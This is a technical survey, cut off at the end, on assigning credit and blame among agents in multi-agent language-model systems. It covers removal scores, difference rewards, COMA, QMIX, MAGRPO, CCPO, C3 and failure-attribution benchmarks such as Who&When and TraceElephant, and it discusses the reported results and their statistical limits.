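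Even so, the choice of formula had little effect on success rates. The researchers changed agents one at a time in the order of each ranking and averaged the success rates across the steps. This average was typically 0.38, and leave-one-out trailed Shapley by 0.004. The kind of change mattered far more, with averages of 0.29 for ablation and 0.49 for prompt optimization. For a developer with a limited budget, I think leave-one-out with the right kind of change is a better choice than Shapley values with the wrong one, unless the team contains duplicate agents.

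### Choosing which agent to change

A developer can use removal scores to choose which agent to remove. On WorkBench, removing the agent whose absence helped most raised success by 3.5 percentage points on the 200 new tasks and cut token use by 26.5%. On BrowseComp-Plus, removing even one agent lowered success. The WorkBench gain is consistent with removal being harmful in 91% of cases, because that figure averages over smaller teams, and an agent that helps a small team can hinder a full one.

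Measuring the effect of a new prompt is a better guide than removal scores to which agent needs one. An existing method, CG-OPO, ranks agents by ablation-based Shapley values and rewrites the prompts of the highest-ranked agents. When Lu and colleagues improved one agent per team, CG-OPO's choice gave 44.2% success, averaged over benchmarks and topologies. Choosing by the measured effect of the new prompt gave 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley. The difference was largest on WorkBench, where choosing by measured effect gained 11 points and CG-OPO's choice gained 4.

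However, this ranking requires a new prompt for every agent before it can begin. It can still help, because using all the new prompts is not always best. On PlanCraft, new prompts for three agents gave 44.2% success, compared with 41.5% for new prompts for every agent, and used 25% fewer tokens. The optimizer also wrote the prompts as a set, so testing one new prompt among old ones may miss gains that appear only when several agents change.

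### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

The choice of score $G$ also matters. When Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, accuracy and ethics scores ranked the agents in nearly opposite orders. In MDTeamGPT, a triage doctor assigns a case to specialists, who discuss it for up to six rounds. A lead physician summarizes the discussion, and reviewers check the result for safety and store lessons for later cases. All the agents ran on GPT-5-mini. Lu and colleagues computed leave-one-out scores on 100 medical exam questions and 200 ethics questions, using Qwen 3.5 27B as the substitute model.

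A developer who measured only accuracy would have had no reason to replace the Specialist's model, and would have missed the largest available improvement in the ethics score. Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by 0.08 but accuracy by only 0.010.

An accuracy change of 0.010 is one exam question in a hundred, so the exact order of the accuracy ranking is doubtful. The 4-point gain in ethics from replacing three agents' models is eight questions out of 200, and chance alone can move a score on that many questions by around three points. A language model also graded half of the ethics answers. The audit is good evidence that the two scores can lead to different judgements of an agent, but weaker evidence about the size of the ethics gain.

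### What the other agents read after a deletion

The main criticism of ablation is that silencing an agent changes what the others read. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen et al.) works out how much this can matter, assuming that the agent sometimes writes a non-empty message and that the system builds later prompts by copying earlier messages into them.

Deleting an agent, so that its message is empty, changes the distribution of inputs that a downstream agent receives. The distributions with and without the deleted agent differ by at least the probability that its message leads to an input that an empty message could never produce. If the downstream agent receives the message word for word, the two distributions hardly overlap. The expected score can change by at most the difference between the distributions multiplied by the gap between the best and worst expected scores over the downstream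 agent's possible inputs.

A developer deciding whether to keep the planner wants the score to include this change. But including it is a problem when the developer uses deletion to judge how much a particular message contributed.

Suppose the planner writes good plans and poor plans equally often. The team's success rate is 0.95 after a good plan and 0.85 after a poor one, which averages to the full team's 0.9. Compared with that average, a good plan is worth +0.05 and a poor plan −0.05. Compared with no plan, where the success rate is 0.6, they are worth +0.35 and +0.25. Changing the baseline from the average to no plan adds the planner's leave-one-out score of 0.3 to both values, so the good plan still ranks above the poor one.

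Suppose the solver's good and poor answers also lead to success rates of 95% and 85%. The team always fails without the solver, so deletion scores these answers at +0.95 and +0.85. The solver's poor answer then scores much higher than the planner's good plan, even though the answer made success less likely and the plan made it more likely.

Deletion shifts the scores of all the alternative messages at one decision point by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The shift differs between decision points, which makes comparisons across agents unreliable. Methods that assign credit to single messages can avoid this problem by comparing each message with others the same agent might have written.

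Chen and colleagues silenced the opening agent, the Reasoner, in a team of three Qwen3-4B agents and measured the shift on 150 maths problems. On 52 of these, the Reasoner's choice of message strongly influenced the final answer, and some messages led to better results than others. Silencing the Reasoner helped on some of these 52 problems and hurt on others, so the shift averaged only +0.02, although its average absolute value was 0.20. Each estimate rests on only 16 runs with the message present, so part of the 0.20 is probably noise.

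On another 23 problems with strong influence, all the Reasoner's messages worked equally well, and silencing the Reasoner changed nothing in 22 of them. These were mostly problems the team always solved or always failed. The researchers also found no detectable difference between deleting the message and replacing it with a meaningless placeholder.

The inputs can change completely while the score stays the same. An agent whose message no other agent reads causes no shift. The measurements cover one role in one small team, and the shift seems likely to be larger where the other agents cannot solve the task alone.

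### Questioning a simulator about one action

The scores above are averages over many tasks. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) instead uses removal to explain one action by one agent. Its method, AXIS, answers questions such as why a self-driving car changed lanes.

A language model sends commands to a driving simulator to remove a vehicle, add one, change a vehicle's behaviour from a chosen moment onward, or retrieve what a vehicle was doing at a given time. After each result, the model drafts an explanation, then sends another command or stops. In the paper's example, vehicle 0 changed lanes to the left. When the model removed vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane, so the model attributed the lane change to vehicle 1 blocking the way.

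The design follows a psychological theory of how people choose explanations. If a drunk driver hits a tree, the crash would not have happened without both the drunkenness and the tree. People still tend to blame the drunkenness, because when they imagine similar situations, the driver crashes when drunk but not when sober.

AXIS improves on imagined removal because the language model only chooses the change, and a simulator works out what follows. However, the model can still draw conclusions without an experiment. In the example, it concluded that vehicle 2 had no influence after only a query about what the vehicle was doing, without removing it.

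The simulator also has to predict how the other agents would react, so it must approximate both the environment and their behaviour well. For a team of language models, this would mean rerunning the agents under all the requirements of a faithful replay.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for all five models, and the accuracy of predictions about where a vehicle was heading by 23% for four of them. Another language model evaluated the explanations, so these results do not show that people would find them equally helpful.

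## Assigning credit for a shared reward to single messages

Removal scores describe how much an agent contributes over many runs. Training a team requires assessing individual messages, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat messages that earned a high reward. A team of language models often gets only one reward, at the end of the run, such as 1 for a correct bill and 0 for a wrong one. By then the planner, the solver and the checker have each written a message. The credit assignment problem is to work out which of those messages helped, since the reward alone doesn't show this.

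### Difference rewards, COMA and QMIX

The simplest solution is to give every agent the team's reward. In a large team the agents then learn slowly, because each one's reward depends mostly on what the others did. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed rewarding each agent for the difference it made:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here $z$ is what all the agents did, $G$ is the team's reward, $z_{-i}$ is what every agent except $i$ did, and $c_i$ is a fixed default that replaces agent $i$'s action. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) sets the default to zero, so the second term is roughly what the team would have earned if the agent had never existed. The agent cannot influence that term, so anything it does to raise its own reward raises the team's reward by the same amount.

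One can also compare an agent's action with its average action instead of its absence, an idea that *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls the Aristocrat utility. Jakob Foerster and colleagues built a training method on a similar comparison, COMA, in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017). COMA gives agent $i$ the credit

$$A_i = Q(s, u) - \sum_{u_i'} \pi_i(u_i')\, Q\big(s, (u_{-i}, u_i')\big)$$

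where $s$ is the situation, $u$ is the set of actions taken, $\pi_i(u_i')$ is the probability that the agent would have chosen action $u_i'$, and $Q$ is the expected reward. The other agents' actions stay fixed. If a unit in the game StarCraft attacks and retreats equally often, and the team's expected reward is 0.6 after an attack and 0.4 after a retreat, then the average is 0.5 and attacking earns a credit of 0.1. A difference of this kind between an action's value and the average is an advantage.

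Two parts of COMA suit StarCraft better than language. The sum runs over every possible action, which is easy for a short list of moves but impossible for all the plans a language model could write. The values of $Q$ also come from a critic, a network that learns to predict rewards. A critic makes sense when it is hard to return to an earlier moment and try another action.

A third approach, value decomposition, gives each agent its own score $Q_i$ and combines them into a team score. The simplest version adds them up. *QMIX* (2018) allows any combination that satisfies

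$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Raising one agent's score can never lower the team's, so when each agent picks its own best action, together these make the best joint action. The limitation is that the ranking of an agent's actions has to stay the same whatever the other agents do (*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

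Suppose two agents each write half of a billing program at the same time. One chooses whether to store prices in dollars or cents, and the other chooses whether to read them as dollars or cents. The program works only if the choices match. The better unit for each agent depends on the other's choice, so its options have no fixed ranking and QMIX cannot represent the reward. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to value decomposition for language models, because the effect of a message depends so much on its context.

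### One score for every message

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGRPO, a method for training teams of language models with a shared reward. The team attempts the same task several times, and MAGRPO scores each run against the average across those runs. Every message in a run gets that run's score.

If six of eight attempts at a bill succeed, the average reward is 0.75. Every message in a successful run then gets +0.25, even a bad plan that the checker repaired, and every message in a failed run gets −0.75, even a perfect plan that the solver misread. Good plans still end up in successful runs more often than bad ones, so training moves in the right direction once there are enough runs to average out the many undeserved rewards and penalties.

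Credit is also harder to assign in longer conversations. *MAS-OPD* (2026) notes that agents write different things in each attempt at a task, so by the second or third turn the same agent is answering different prompts. An agent with an easy prompt may then get more credit than one with a hard prompt, even if it did worse work. AT-GRPO, the method of *Stronger-MAS* (2025), compares only messages that the same agent wrote at the same turn. According to Chen and colleagues, it samples these messages from the same context, scores each with an immediate check, and continues only the best. It raised accuracy on planning tasks from between 14 and 47% with single-agent training to between 96.0 and 99.5%. An immediate check suits puzzles such as Sudoku, one of its test tasks, but in most teams a planner's message has no obvious score until the work is finished.

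### Removing an agent during training

Li and colleagues bring difference rewards to language models in a method called CCPO. Their team has a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

where $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the reward for the team's answer and $R_{\text{solo}}$ is the reward when the Solver answers the same question alone. With rewards of 1 and 0, the Thinker gets +1 if only the team succeeds, −1 if only the lone Solver succeeds, and 0 if they do equally well. A shared reward would encourage the Thinker after every success, including those where the Solver didn't need it. CCPO cannot treat the Solver the same way, because a team without one produces no answer, so the Solver's credit combines the team's result with its own.

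As noted earlier, ablation shifts the scores of all the messages at one decision point by the same amount. This is less of a problem in training than it might seem. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the Thinker's message leaves the average training update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible messages must add up to one, so the effects of an equal shift in their scores cancel out on average.

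The shift can still make training noisier. In the earlier example, a good plan was worth +0.35 and a poor one +0.25 compared with no plan. With these values, training on one poor plan makes poor plans more likely, and this is corrected only once the model has also trained on enough good ones. Compared with the average plan, the poor plan is worth −0.05, so training on even one poor plan makes poor plans less likely.

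CCPO's results are mixed. Compared with a shared reward, it raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for four different models. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, it raised one model's accuracy from 42.5% to 52.5% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45.0%. With a different training rule, Olmo 3 7B scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with a shared reward. Each figure comes from one training run, and chance alone could produce any of the four MATH500 gains. CCPO also used more computation than training with the shared reward.

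### C3, step by step

CCPO scores the Thinker's message by comparing it with sending no message. C3, from Chen and colleagues, compares a message with other messages that the same agent could have written, and runs each of them to the end. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 84 works up to May 2026 and found no other method that explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages.

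For the planner in the notebook system, C3 would work like this:

1. Freeze all the models, run the team on a task, and record everything each agent reads and writes.
2. Return to the point where the planner writes its plan, and sample $n$ alternative plans from exactly the same input.
3. Insert each plan in turn and let the solver and the checker finish the run. Do this $c$ times per plan and average the rewards.
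4. From each plan's average, subtract the mean of the other plans' averages.

If $R_{j,m}$ is the reward in replay $m$ of plan $j$, the last two steps are

$$\hat{Q}_j = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{m=1}^{c} R_{j,m}, \qquad \hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \hat{Q}_k$$

The solver's and the checker's messages get their credit the same way, each from its own restart point. Training then makes messages with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It uses PPO, a standard rule that limits how much one update can change a model.

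Suppose the planner writes four plans and each gets four replays.

| Plan | Successes | Success rate | Mean of the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.417 | +0.333 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.583 | −0.333 |

The comparison for plan A leaves out A itself, because A's success would otherwise raise the standard it is measured against. Including all four plans would shrink A's advantage to 0.25.

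When the trace is complete enough for an exact replay, these advantages are right on average. The proof by Chen and colleagues also assumes that nobody changes the number of replays in response to early results, for example by giving extra replays to plans that start well.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes C3 differently, as a method that replaces a turn with a default and has a language model estimate what would have followed. The current version of C3 replaces a message with sampled alternatives and has the agents actually finish the run.

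### How much of an advantage is luck

The noise in an advantage has two sources, the replays of the message itself and the replays of the messages it is up against. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward after a given message, and $B = nc$ is the number of replays at this decision point, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{A}_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{c(n-1)} = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

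In the example, $n$ is 4 and $B$ is 16. A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25 when both values are equally likely, so the formula gives a variance of 0.083. The standard deviation is about 0.29, nearly as large as plan A's advantage of 0.333. Even if all four plans had a true success rate of 50%, more than half of such experiments would have at least one plan with three or more successes and another with one or none. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many replays, or 64 here.

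For a fixed number of replays, the noise is lowest with two alternatives. But two alternatives allow only one comparison, so the formula doesn't determine how many to use.

Chen and colleagues checked the formula on six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, and the measured variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance. The formula doesn't include the number of agents. A longer workflow still does worse if its total budget stays the same, because each decision point gets a smaller share. If eight alternatives were divided among five decision points, some points would have only one, and C3 would have nothing to compare it with.

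### Running the alternatives or predicting them

A trained critic takes less compute than C3 because it needs no replays. To compare the two, Chen and colleagues used two copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. One copy, the Reasoner, writes a plan for a maths problem, and the other, the Actor, writes the solution. They collected 500 decision points, with four alternative plans for each and four replays per plan. They trained a critic on 400 of the decision points and tested it on the other 100.

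To get the correct ranking of the plans, they ran 16 fresh replays of each one. C3's ranking from four replays had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference, and the critic's had 0.29. These averages cover the 79 test points where the reference and both methods ranked some plans above others. Giving the critic up to four times as much training data didn't close the gap.

The reference is noisy too. A second set of 16 replays per plan agreed with the first at only 0.73, so C3's four replays matched the reference almost as well as 16 fresh ones did. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) argues more generally that a finite set of replays has limited resolution and cannot serve as ground truth. The critic was a small text encoder that read at most 1,024 tokens, and a larger one might predict better, so the result is stronger evidence for C3 than against critics in general.

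### Longer workflows

C3 ranks messages much less reliably in some longer workflows. For the first message in each workflow, Chen and colleagues split each alternative's four replays into two pairs, ranked the alternatives once with each pair, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

| Workflow | Decision points | Agreement | Variance of true values | Variance from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
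| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The fourth column is the estimated variance in the alternatives' true quality, and the last is the sampling variance of an average over four replays. From the top row to the bottom, the sampling variance roughly doubles, while the variance in true quality shrinks by a factor of about 25. In the ten-agent chain, the alternatives are almost equally good. On these figures, each half would need more than a hundred replays per alternative, instead of two, for the halves to agree as well as they do in the two-agent chain.

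C3 may still work in some long workflows. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and one restatement is probably about as good as another. The two agents with two turns each did far better than the three-agent chain despite making more decisions. Nobody has published the same measurement for later messages in the long chains, where the differences could be larger.

The agreement figures also leave out decision points where one or both halves gave every alternative the same score. This left 326 of 500 points in the two-agent chain and only 163 in the workflow with two turns each.

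### Training with C3

To test whether better credit assignment improves the team's performance, Chen and colleagues trained the Reasoner and Actor with C3, MAGRPO, and MAPPO, which uses a critic. They gave each method eight complete runs per problem, repeated the training five times with different random seeds, and limited each message to 512 tokens.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
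|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 3.3% | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 5.3% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 8.0% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

On MATH500, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.48 to 9.08. The other three differences could be due to chance. CMATH and GSM8K left little room for improvement because the model did well on them before training, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

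The advantage was much smaller when messages could be up to 2,048 tokens long. The untrained model then scored 88.5% on MATH500, C3 raised this to 89.5%, and MAPPO reached 88.9%. MAGRPO reached 89.0% partway through training but later collapsed and finished at 1.9%. The untrained model scored higher with the 2,048-token limit than the C3-trained team did with the 512-token limit. Some of the 8-point gain under the shorter limit may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens, although the two setups also used different decoding settings.

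C3 also had the highest average across four benchmarks in the longer setting, rising from 63.0% to 65.3% while MAPPO reached 64.2%. But the comparison used only one trained team per method, so it is weak evidence of how often C3 would do best. On the evidence so far, C3 is a good way to train a small team on problems with checkable answers, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### What the replays cost

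C3 used fewer tokens than the competing methods in these experiments, even though it runs every alternative. In the longer setting it used 120.0 million, compared with 191.9 million for MAPPO and 213.6 million for MAGRPO. C3 saves tokens by reusing each plan for several solutions. It samples two plans and four solutions for each, a total of ten messages, whereas eight separate runs would require eight plans and eight solutions, or sixteen messages. The four solutions to each plan also serve as that plan's replays, so one set of runs provides credit for both agents.

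The saving depends on keeping the tree of alternatives small. Suppose C3 gives each decision point in a chain its own four alternatives, with four replays each. A two-agent chain then takes 24 new messages per task. A ten-agent chain takes 760, because each replay of an early alternative requires up to nine further messages. The number of new messages grows roughly with the square of the chain's length.

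One way to reduce the number of replays is to test fewer decisions. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to read a run and select a segment that seems important, then generates new continuations only from that segment. Credit is calculated from these continuations, so a poor selection can waste compute or miss a message, but the language model can't invent a score.

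Another way is to make each replay more informative. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses the same random numbers for everything that happens after each alternative. Subtracting one alternative's reward from another's then cancels much of the noise. Zhang notes that this doesn't change the quantity being estimated, provided each run on its own still follows the normal probabilities. The method requires tools that always return the same result or a stored one. The benefit probably fades as the conversations diverge, since the same random number can pick a very different word in a different sentence.

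### Mistakes that every alternative shares

C3 compares a message with what the same agent would otherwise have written, so it cannot detect an error that all the alternatives contain. In the $306 bill example, the planner has read the wrong discount rule in the notebook. Every plan it samples is likely to include that rule and lead to a $306 bill when replayed. All the plans then get an advantage of zero, and so do the checker's alternatives, since they come from the same notebook entry. Training on these scores would teach the team nothing about the mistake, and an investigator who relied on them would have no reason to suspect the notebook.

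The trace also has to include the notebook, or the credit can be wrong no matter how much data is collected. Zhang proves that records of text, actions and rewards can leave open even whether a message helps or harms. Suppose an unrecorded notebook setting is on half the time. The planner writes plan A when it is on and plan B when it is off, and every run succeeds. Perhaps A always works and B works only when the setting is off, in which case using A everywhere would succeed 50 percentage points more often than using B everywhere. Or perhaps B always works and A works only when the setting is on, which makes B better by the same margin. Both possibilities produce the same log. Telling them apart requires restoring the setting and trying each plan with it on and off.

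## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Removal scores and C3 both need many runs of a system. A developer often has only the log of one failed run and wants to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this task failure attribution.

Finding the agent and step that caused a failure is a narrower problem than finding which kinds of failure are common. MAST, a taxonomy based on more than 1,600 traces, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), it shows that coordination breakdowns and poor system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. This complicates failure attribution, which has to name an agent even when the fault is, for example, that no agent was assigned to check units.

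Suppose the planner, solver and checker have to bill a customer for 50 metres of rope at $2 a metre. The right total is $100. The log of the failed run has six steps:

1. The planner reads the order.
2. The planner writes a plan, which gives the length as 50 feet.
3. The solver looks up the price per metre.
4. The solver converts 50 feet to 15.24 metres and calculates a bill of $30.48.
5. The checker opens the original order.
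6. The checker approves the bill.

The planner introduced the error, the solver used it and the checker missed it. Which of them caused the failure depends on the rule.

### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed one such rule and built a benchmark around it, Who&When. Let $\tau$ be the failed run, let $Z$ be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that results from correcting a mistake at step $t$. The decisive step is

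$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. In the rope example, correcting either the plan or the checker's decision would have led to a $100 bill. The plan came first, so the decisive step is step 2 and the planner is responsible.

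The benchmark contains logs of 184 failed attempts to answer real-world questions, such as ones that require searching the web. Magentic-One, a hand-designed team with an orchestrator, produced 58 of the logs. The other 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically, one for each question. Three experts labelled the logs, discussed the cases they were unsure about and checked each other's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, and the experts were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels. The rule depends on what would have happened if a mistake had been corrected, but the experts judged this by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems.

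Better tools can make this reading easier. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a run at three levels: the overall plan and how it went, the separate actions and their outcomes, and the raw log of each operation. Twelve developers diagnosed a faulty system with DiLLS and with a version that showed only the raw log. They identified more potential errors with DiLLS and found the work less mentally demanding. Identifying more potential errors may not make a diagnosis more accurate, though, and the tool only covers systems with a central orchestrator.

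### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having GPT-4o do the experts' job:

- **All-at-once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step-by-step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

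They ran each method on both groups of logs, with and without telling the model the correct answer to the original question. Averaged over these four settings, the accuracies were:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The all-at-once method was the best at finding the agent, but it did worse than guessing when it had to find the step. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result on steps to language models' difficulty in picking out one detail from a long text. The step-by-step method keeps the text short, but the model has to decide whether an action was a mistake before it can see what the action led to.

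On the Magentic-One logs, no single method found the right step more than 9% of the time, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Using all-at-once to choose the agent, then step-by-step on only that agent's steps, raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%. This took about 149,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for all-at-once. Stronger reasoning models from that time did not reliably help. OpenAI's o1 was better than GPT-4o at finding the step but worse at finding the agent with all-at-once, and DeepSeek R1 was mostly slightly worse than GPT-4o.

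A developer may only need to know roughly where to look. All-at-once came within five steps of the expert's answer in 43% of the Magentic-One logs, though a window of that size covers most of a short log. The methods also did better across many logs than on individual logs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures in Magentic-One, though a model that chose that agent every time would also get this right.

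These figures are a 2025 baseline. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gave the all-at-once prompt to a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which found the right step in 22.3% of the 184 logs and the right agent in 58.7%.

### A different rule for the same run

The rule under which the checker is to blame for the $306 bill comes from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, where Chen and colleagues use it for their benchmark, TraceElephant. Under this rule, step 6 is decisive in the rope example because the checker could have caught the planner's error there but didn't.

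Step 2 is the useful answer for a developer who wants to stop wrong units from entering the system, and step 6 for one who wants to know why a safeguard failed. But a method that always names the agent that introduced the error would be marked correct for this run on one benchmark and incorrect on the other.

The formal version of Chen and colleagues' rule selects the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. This is hard to apply literally to language models, because a later agent almost always has a small chance of noticing an error, so the decisive step would tend to fall later in the log. The annotators therefore have to consider each agent's role. If the checker's only job had been to check the layout of the bill, the planner would be responsible, even though the checker might have noticed the wrong unit by luck.

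To apply this rule, an investigator needs to know what each agent was supposed to do and what it could see. If the solver's prompt included the original order and an instruction to check the plan against it, the solver might share the blame. The investigator cannot determine this from a log that contains only what the agents wrote. After examining the Who&When logs, Chen and colleagues concluded that in at least 21% of cases a developer could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

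Benchmarks can even number steps differently. Magentic-One's runs average about 29 calls to a language model in both benchmarks, but Who&When divides them into more steps, partly because it splits the choice of the next speaker into several. The exact step named as the cause of a failure therefore depends partly on how finely the log divides the run.

### TraceElephant

TraceElephant records each agent's full input as well as its output, along with its tool calls and the system's design. Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs, of which 220 failed: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a program that fixes software bugs. SWE-Agent runs on a single model, so the labels for its runs name modules instead of agents.

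Three annotators labelled the failures. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So even experienced developers with full traces often chose different steps. The scores are a little uncertain, because the paper also says that the annotators divided the traces among themselves in the first round, and an agreement score requires at least two people to label the same trace.

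Chen and colleagues tested the three prompting methods and two methods that use an agent to investigate. The first agent can list every output and open the input and output of any step before it answers. The second can also replay part of the run. All five methods used GPT-4o, and the table shows results averaged over the three systems.

| Method | Agent, answer known | Step, answer known | Agent, answer unknown | Step, answer unknown |
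|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 58.0% | 22.7% |
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% | 37.4% | 9.1% |
| Step-by-step | 60.9% | 16.7% | 54.0% | 12.5% |
| Log-reading agent | 65.9% | 30.3% | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Log-reading agent with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 27.6% |

"Answer known" means that the investigator has the correct answer to the question or, for software bugs, the results of the tests.

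Hiding the inputs and the system description lowered the log-reading agent's step accuracy from 30% to 17% and its agent accuracy from 66% to 54%. Hiding the inputs alone lowered step accuracy to 19%, which is most of the drop. The paper reports the benefit of full traces as a 76% improvement, which is the relative increase from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. Given only outputs, all-at-once scored 51% for agents and 16% for steps, close to its results on the CaptainAgent logs in Who&When. This suggests that missing inputs made the earlier benchmark harder, though its rule and step counts also differ.

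The step-by-step method was much worse than the all-at-once method at finding the step that caused the failure, the reverse of the result on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model struggled as text from their longer traces accumulated. The rule may also matter, because an investigator that stops at step 2 never reads step 6, where a checker has a chance to catch the error.

Early errors were the hardest to find. When Chen and colleagues divided the Magentic-One failures into three equal groups by when the decisive step occurred, accuracy was 8% for the earliest group and 52% for the latest. A bad early decision can look reasonable until something later fails because of it.

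Replay added only 3 percentage points to step accuracy, or about seven of the 220 failures. The method takes up to three suspect steps from the log-reading agent, along with a prediction of what each should have produced. It then reruns the task, changes the input at the suspect step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checks the next three steps. It stops there because Chen and colleagues found that many failures came from problems throughout the system, which one correction might not overcome. The replay tests only whether behaviour improves for a few steps, so the small gain is weak evidence about what replaying runs to the end could add.

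### Models trained to find the fault

A developer could also train a model specifically for this task, but it needs many labelled failures, and labelling them by hand takes 27 minutes per log. AgenTracer produces labelled failures automatically by replaying failed runs with changes and by planting errors in runs, then trains a language model on them. Its dataset, TracerTraj, has become a benchmark for other methods.

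Jiang and colleagues' method, ASCon, is a much smaller model that doesn't generate text. An existing text encoder turns each step into a list of numbers. The model then combines each step with the steps before and after it. It handles earlier and later steps separately because earlier steps help show whether an action was wrong, while later ones show its consequences. It also builds a summary of each agent from that agent's steps and uses the summary to reassess each step. Finally, it gives every agent and step a probability of being at fault.

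After training on 3,208 TracerTraj runs, ASCon found the right step in 63.3% of 790 test runs and the right agent in 81.0%. On the same test, Jiang and colleagues measured 22.4% for steps and 62.7% for agents with AgenTracer, and 52.7% and 75.2% with StepFinder, another small trained model. A later table in the paper lists 66.2% for steps with the full version of ASCon, which is inconsistent with the 63.3% figure.

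Without further training, ASCon did much worse on Who&When. It found the right step in 20.1% of the logs, compared with 19.0% for StepFinder and about 14% for random guessing. The TracerTraj training and test runs came from the same six systems, so the models may have learned how those systems fail. They may also have learned what planted errors look like, which could differ from the mistakes agents make on their own.

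ASCon was more useful as an input to other methods. When Jiang and colleagues added its probabilities to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt, step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%, or 80 of the 184 logs. Separately, the two methods solved at most 78 different logs, so DeepSeek must have found some steps that neither had ranked first, perhaps by choosing among ASCon's lower-ranked steps. The gains were smaller with other methods, including 4 points for AgenTracer, so the DeepSeek result is worth repeating.

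### Tracing how an error spreads

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model but gives it a more structured procedure, called EMFA. The model first finds the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer. It then marks which earlier steps each step drew information from, and follows these links backwards from the failure. Finally, it works forwards, noting where an error enters, is passed on, changes or is corrected. In the rope example, this would trace the $30.48 bill back to the 15.24 metres and then to the plan, and show that the solver only passed on the planner's error.

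EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress, since these failures may have no single false statement to trace. It takes up to two suspects from each analysis. A language model then judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

Liao and colleagues compared EMFA with other methods on Who&When, without giving any of them the correct answers. A selection of the results, with agent accuracy before step accuracy:

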